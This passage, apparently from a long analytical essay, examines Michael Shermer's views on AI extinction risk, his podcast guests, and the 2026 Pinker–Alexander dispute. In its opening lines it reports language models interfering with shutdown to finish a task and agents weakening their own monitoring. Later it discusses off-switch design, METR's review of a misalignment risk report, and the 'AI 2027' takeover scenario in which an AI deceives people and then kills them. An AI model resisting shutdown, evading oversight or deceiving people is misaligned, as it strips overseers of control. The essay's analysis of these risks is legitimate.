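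Researchers have since reported experiments in which language models interfered with a shutdown to finish a task. In a related case outside the laboratory, the OpenAI agents weakened their own monitoring. Humans could still control these systems, so Schmidt's answer works for now. It is less convincing for an AI that can copy itself to other computers, a possibility that Shermer reports from Barrat's book, because a switch stops only the machine it is connected to. People might also be unwilling to press the switch if a hospital or an army had come to depend on the system.

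Graves thinks that a reliable off switch may be possible, but that researchers first have to learn how to build a system that will accept being shut down and repaired. He thinks they should learn this before they need it.

### The world hasn't ended yet

Shermer ends his 2017 column by appealing to what he calls the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". His longer article from that year, in the version on Pocketmags, opens with a list of past alarms that includes nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid strikes, Vladimir Putin, and Donald Trump.

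If people have repeatedly and wrongly predicted the end of the world, they are probably too quick to predict it, and the next person to do so should have to show better evidence. This is an ordinary use of a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. It works best against forecasters who keep using the same bad method, such as preachers who calculate a date from scripture and recalculate it when the date passes.

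The perfect survival record that Shermer cites can't show that the risk is zero. Suppose that a dozen past threats each had an independent 10% chance of ending humanity. Humanity would still have about a 28% chance of surviving all twelve, and the survivors would have the same record. Many of the warnings on his list also had no date. Nobody has refuted the warning about nuclear war, for example, since the weapons still exist.

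A deeper problem with the record is that nobody could survive to add a correct forecast of human extinction to it. If 50 of 100 planets with people like us destroyed themselves after someone had warned of it, historians on the other 50 would report that such warnings had a success rate of 0%. If only one planet had destroyed itself, historians on the other 99 would report the same rate. We therefore can't use that figure to work out how often planets like ours destroy themselves. Smaller disasters and near misses are better evidence because people live to record them. So are the extinctions of other species, one of which the first guest on Shermer's show came to discuss.

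In his 2024 essay in Skeptic, Shermer omits the percentage and instead writes that "science and technologies never lead to utopian or dystopian societies". Survivors of a dystopia could at least check that claim, but it too provides little evidence about a technology with no close precedent.

### How much caution is enough?

The later essay is more cautious in other ways. The title of the 2017 article said that AI "is Not an Existential Threat", and Torres objected that nobody was in a position to be so sure. The matching section heading in 2024 says "Very Likely Not". This is a real concession, because if "very likely" meant 99%, the remaining 1% would amount to about 80 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, not counting future generations.

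Shermer concedes even more by recommending the Center for AI Safety's four kinds of risk. The summary he prints in Skeptic warns that competition could push companies and armies to hand over control to AI, and that accidents in automated warfare could escalate before people can intervene. It also cites Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as disasters that came from failures inside organizations. Trained people were in charge in all three cases. Anyone who takes these dangers seriously can't also assume that people will use whatever time they have to prevent a disaster.

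He still rejects the precautionary principle. As he describes it, the principle puts the burden of proof on skeptics whenever something might do great harm to many people, even if there is no evidence that it will. He objects that it is hard to prove a future harm won't happen, that the principle causes needless public alarm and anxiety, and that a pause in AI research would itself do harm, especially by delaying drugs and medical treatments that could save lives.

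The first objection succeeds against a demand for proof of perfect safety, but not against a demand for good evidence, which regulators already require for a new drug or airliner. The second assumes that the alarm is needless, which Shermer has to show and which depends on the size of the risk. The third is the strongest, because if AI would have produced a cure five years earlier, some patients will die from the delay, and they are as real as anyone a pause might protect. But a delayed cure still arrives, while extinction is permanent. Shermer ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch on how much humanity could achieve with the right knowledge, but a better future also means there is more to lose by rushing.

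Defant adds a military argument against a pause. In Skeptic, he cites analysts who expect China to keep developing AI whatever anyone else does, and he fears that a Chinese lead could upset the balance that deters an invasion of Taiwan. He puts this in terms of a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. This is a serious objection to a pause by one country, but a much weaker one to a pause that both sides agree to and can verify. Defant would doubt that China would agree. The race he describes is also the kind that the Center for AI Safety lists as a danger.

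A more recent assessment gives Shermer some support. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report in August 2026. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the first of these in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July, and METR's best guess was that this was right.

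METR's main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, rather than that Anthropic had trained them well or could keep them in check. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Shermer expects people to build in the checks while AI is still weak, but on METR's account, safety in July 2026 still depended mostly on that weakness.

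## What have Shermer and the guests said about AI on the show?

AI is a main subject of at least nine episodes, and five of those are about where it is heading. Three of the five guests are worried: the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the writer Robert Wright. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel is enthusiastic, and Steven Pinker thinks most of the fear of extinction is misplaced. None of the nine episodes paired a worried guest with an unworried one, so any objections had to come from Shermer.

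AI takes up little of the show's time. Of the 50 episodes Shermer released between 2 December 2025 and 3 June 2026, three had AI as a main subject, none was mainly about its risks, and four were about UFOs. Of the 18 episodes from early August to late November 2026, two were about AI, and both discussed human extinction. Skeptic's show notes usually list the topics and some of Shermer's questions, but seldom include the guest's replies.

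### Russell, Goertzel and Marcus

Russell appeared on the show in 2020, when it was still called Science Salon. The episode, listed in Skeptic's *Michael Shermer Show* archive, is named after his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, so his worry is hard to dismiss as an outsider's.

The book attributes the danger to the usual way of building AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. Russell would rather build machines that try to give people what they want but start out uncertain what that is. Such a machine has a reason to accept correction. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20 (the numbers are invented). If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the owner can recognize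 a bad plan and will switch the machine off in time, leaving the off switch working gives an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The coffee machine in Russell's off-switch example is certain of its objective, so it gains nothing by letting anyone interrupt it.

Deferring to the owner loses its advantage if the owner often misjudges plans or the machine becomes confident that it knows better. Russell and Shermer still both expect engineers to be able to make AI safe, but Shermer thinks they can add checks as they go, whereas Russell thinks they have to change the basic design.

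Shermer had two AI guests in September 2024, two months after he published his protopia essay. One was Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI and whose new book, *The Consciousness Explosion*, was a guide to the coming singularity. According to Skeptic, he and Shermer discussed AI dystopia, AI utopia and AI protopia, the three possibilities in the essay's title. Goertzel expected a leap, while Shermer expected gradual progress.

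They also discussed which values an AI should be aligned with. An AI perfectly aligned with its user is not reassuring if the user is a dictator. Other topics included whether AGI could solve political and economic problems, and how anyone would know that an AI was sentient.

Marcus was the other guest that month. He is known for pointing out how unreliable language models are, and The Michael Shermer Show's *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) describes him as also warning that AI might bring about the collapse of democracy or even human extinction. These views are compatible, because an unreliable machine can do a lot of damage if companies deploy it widely and governments allow it. Marcus accuses the big technology companies of manipulating both the public and the government, and his book proposes eight remedies, from data rights to strict oversight. He and Shermer also discussed what the show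 notes call the 12 biggest threats of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

Shermer's arguments about what a machine could want don't apply to most threats of this sort, because the motives belong to people. Shermer had just rejected the precautionary principle in print, while Marcus wanted regulators to act before it was too late, but the notes mention no disagreement in their discussion of private versus government regulation. In September 2024, the episode was the only item under "AI safety" on the magazine's website. Skeptic's *Taming Silicon Valley* summed up Marcus's message there as balancing innovation with responsibility.

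### Robert Wright compares training with evolution

Several later episodes covered other AI topics. Skeptic lists one on the ethical treatment of animals and AI soon after the show's 500th episode. In December 2025, Chris Edwards, a teacher who often writes for *Skeptic*, argued that AI could make sense of science without following the order in which people happened to make discoveries. In March 2026, Jeremy Jones described using AI to look for fraud in government spending.

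The psychologist Jay McClelland, one of the founders of modern neural networks, appeared on the show with the neuroscientist Gaurav Suri that same December. Skeptic's *The Emergent Mind* describes their theme as how simple units can interact to produce very complex behavior in ant colonies, brains and computers. Behavior that arises this way is a problem for Shermer's view that somebody would have to program dangerous emotions into an AI, though the guests weren't there to talk about extinction.

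Wright gave this more weight when he came on the show on 4 August 2026 to discuss *The God Test*. According to Skeptic's *Are We Building a God?*, he argues that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, resembles evolution in an important sense. The networks find their own solutions and sometimes recreate mental functions that natural selection built into human brains. Wright thinks this helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly, and expects more independent systems and recursive self-improvement to speed up progress further.

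The comparison weakens Shermer's argument that machines lack an urge to dominate because they never evolved. If training can shape an AI partly as natural selection shapes animals, the AI might acquire something like a motive even if no engineer intended it. But the comparison doesn't show which motives to expect. Training keeps whatever scores well on the tasks a company sets, rather than whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce. Persistence may well help a network write software, but jealousy has no obvious use in that task.

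Shermer pressed Wright on whether an AI understands what it says, whether it could be conscious, and why a superintelligence would seek power. He also asked whether extinction was a realistic possibility or what the notes call "science-fiction doomerism". They discussed the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. If he is right, an AI may understand nothing, but that wouldn't make it safe, because the man in the room could still give out instructions for a bioweapon without understanding them.

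The conversation also covered bioweapons, cyberattacks, AI deception, surveillance, an arms race between the United States and China, and the concentration of power in governments and technology companies. Wright's last question was what kind of god people are going to build, and whether they are mature enough to survive it. Shermer had complained in 2024 that the grandest hopes for AI sounded too much like religion. Wright, who was worried about AI, also used religious language and put "God" in the title.

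### Pinker declines a duel

Shermer released his conversation with Pinker on 27 November 2026, at the end of a two-month public argument between Pinker and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. On 20 September, after some of Pinker's posts had annoyed him, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate.

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, turned Alexander down six days later. He called formal debates with an audience vote a spectator sport, and objected that they squeeze a complicated issue into two sides, reward zingers, and produce a result that depends on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one, which his side won after an opponent opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker said he admired Alexander and had never insulted him, but he stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning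 with the paperclip maximizer.

Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, and said he had proposed one because California doesn't allow duels. He really wanted to read Pinker's sentences aloud to him and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each one. Pinker used those words as the heading for the first part of a much longer essay on 23 November, so Alexander's letter answers the September letter, not the essay.

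### Is "smarter" one thing?

In his September letter, Pinker objects that the doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to AI, and finally to a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can't know more about the world than it can learn from observation and experiment.

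Alexander thinks his argument requires a much weaker claim than the theory Pinker attacks. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point surpass humans. He also defends the idea of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have reported something similar in rats, other primates and birds. Similarly, the AI models that translate best tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

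That is roughly what one would expect if each new model is larger and trained on more data than the last, because all of its skills then improve together. The reason they improve together hardly matters for Alexander's purpose.

However, constant improvement doesn't guarantee that a model will pass any particular level. If each generation closed half the remaining distance to a ceiling, GPT-100 would be better than GPT-99 but still below the ceiling. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but he sees no good argument for putting the ceiling just below human ability. He mentions that an internal OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A ceiling just below human level is now very hard to believe in, at least in mathematics.

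This doesn't refute Pinker's point about observation and experiment, because a proof needs no laboratory. An AI with a brilliant idea for a drug would still have to test it. But people have to test their ideas too, and an AI could outmaneuver them without knowing everything. Pinker's argument is good against an all-knowing machine but weaker against one that is merely much better than people at most things.

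Alexander also attacks Pinker's record. In 2022, they took part in a written debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and with Marcus, who had noticed that GPT-3 could fail to add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that such failures would disappear in larger models, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could later do the sum. In 2023, Pinker pointed out that AI couldn't work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

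Alexander takes this to mean that Pinker thought at each stage that AI was unlikely to get smarter. The 2023 remark doesn't go that far, since AI can improve a great deal without improving exponentially. Still, anyone who relied on Pinker's view of what AI couldn't do would have been proved wrong within about a year. His bad forecast about trophies doesn't refute his separate argument that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate.

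### Where do the odds come from?

Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with "AI 2027", a forecast published in April 2025 that Alexander helped write. The forecast has more than one ending. In the one Pinker quotes, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe that alignment is solved. It cures most diseases, ends poverty, and covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It decides that the remaining humans are in the way, and in mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

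Pinker evidently expects a plain retelling of the story to sound absurd, and the chemical spray that sets off the infections does make it sound like a film. But Alexander's worry doesn't depend on the spray, and a detailed story with a good ending would be just as unlikely to come true exactly as told.

Pinker adds that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the authors' single most likely year when they published, though he acknowledges that their median estimates were somewhat later. In the passage he quotes, people die in 2030, though a reader might think the forecasters expected doomsday in 2027. An uneventful New Year's Eve in 2027 would therefore count against the forecast's timetable but wouldn't settle whether AI will kill anyone.

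Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker remarks that this is higher than the chance of Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination, and links to a betting market. The two numbers differ because someone will win the nomination and people who bet badly on it will lose money, while nobody could collect on a bet that everyone would die.

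Pinker's phrase "moods with decimal points" best summarizes his complaint. Hollis Robbins (2026) picked it out in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, and gave Pinker the win by two and a half points to one.

The phrase is partly fair, because no record of past cases supports a figure of 25% over one of 5%. Forecasters can earn trust on other questions if about a quarter of the events they give a 25% chance actually happen, but skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction. Pinker has the same difficulty, because he is also judging how likely a scenario is when he calls it preposterous. He just doesn't give a number, which would let other people see how much is at stake. For example, even if Alexander's estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still be 2% to 3%.

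### Chips, power and people

Robbins also reports that Pinker regards AI's dependence on people to make its chips and generate its electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander thinks people will hand over the power themselves.

Pinker is surely right about the present. An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running, so even a completely selfish one would have a reason to keep engineers alive. The story in "AI 2027" allows for this, because its AI builds the factories and solar panels before it kills people. An AI would have this reason to spare people only while it depended on them, so the disagreement is about whether people would help to end that dependence. Building that many factories would take years of human cooperation, which would give people many chances to refuse, but it would also be very profitable, which would give them a reason to go along.

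Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Robbins notes that both consider AI dangerous and want regulation rather than a ban. Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for the harm they do, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. They differ again if safety research fails, in which case Alexander would favor a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours.

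They disagree much more about whether an AI could suffer. Pinker calls concern about it "depraved". Alexander points to a "pain vector", a pattern inside a model that researchers associate with pain, and compares the doubters to surgeons who once operated on infants without anesthesia.

Pinker appeared on Shermer's show four days after the essay. According to the notes, the episode covers whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where the precise-sounding odds of extinction come from. These are Pinker's usual objections. He had good reasons to refuse a debate, and he had answered Alexander at length in writing. But the interview was weak because only Shermer was there to put Alexander's side, and he had been quoting Pinker on AI with approval since 2017.

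### Has Shermer changed his mind?

Shermer's latest full statement on AI risk appears to be his July 2024 essay. In eight of the 50 episodes from December 2025 to early June 2026, Shermer talked by himself, but none of the eight was about AI. Their subjects included Venezuela, Jeffrey Epstein, the resurrection and newly released UFO files.

One of them introduced his book *Truth*, which came out in January 2026. In it he defends the old rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and says that changing your mind is a strength. The rule is hard to apply to AI because it's extraordinary to claim that a machine will kill everyone, but also to claim that people will stay in charge of something far smarter than they are, and nobody has much evidence for either claim.

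Shermer's questions have changed very little. In August 2026 he asked Wright why a superintelligence would ever seek power, which was the main objection in his 2017 column, and he raised it again with Pinker in November. He and Wright also discussed subjects the column had not covered, including cyberattacks, surveillance and the power of technology companies. Shermer had already acknowledged dangers like these in 2024, when he recommended the Center for AI Safety's list.

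The titles of the two episodes are weak evidence of Shermer's own view, because a podcast title usually advertises the guest's opinion. Wright's episode is called "Are We Building a God?" and Pinker's is called "AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up".
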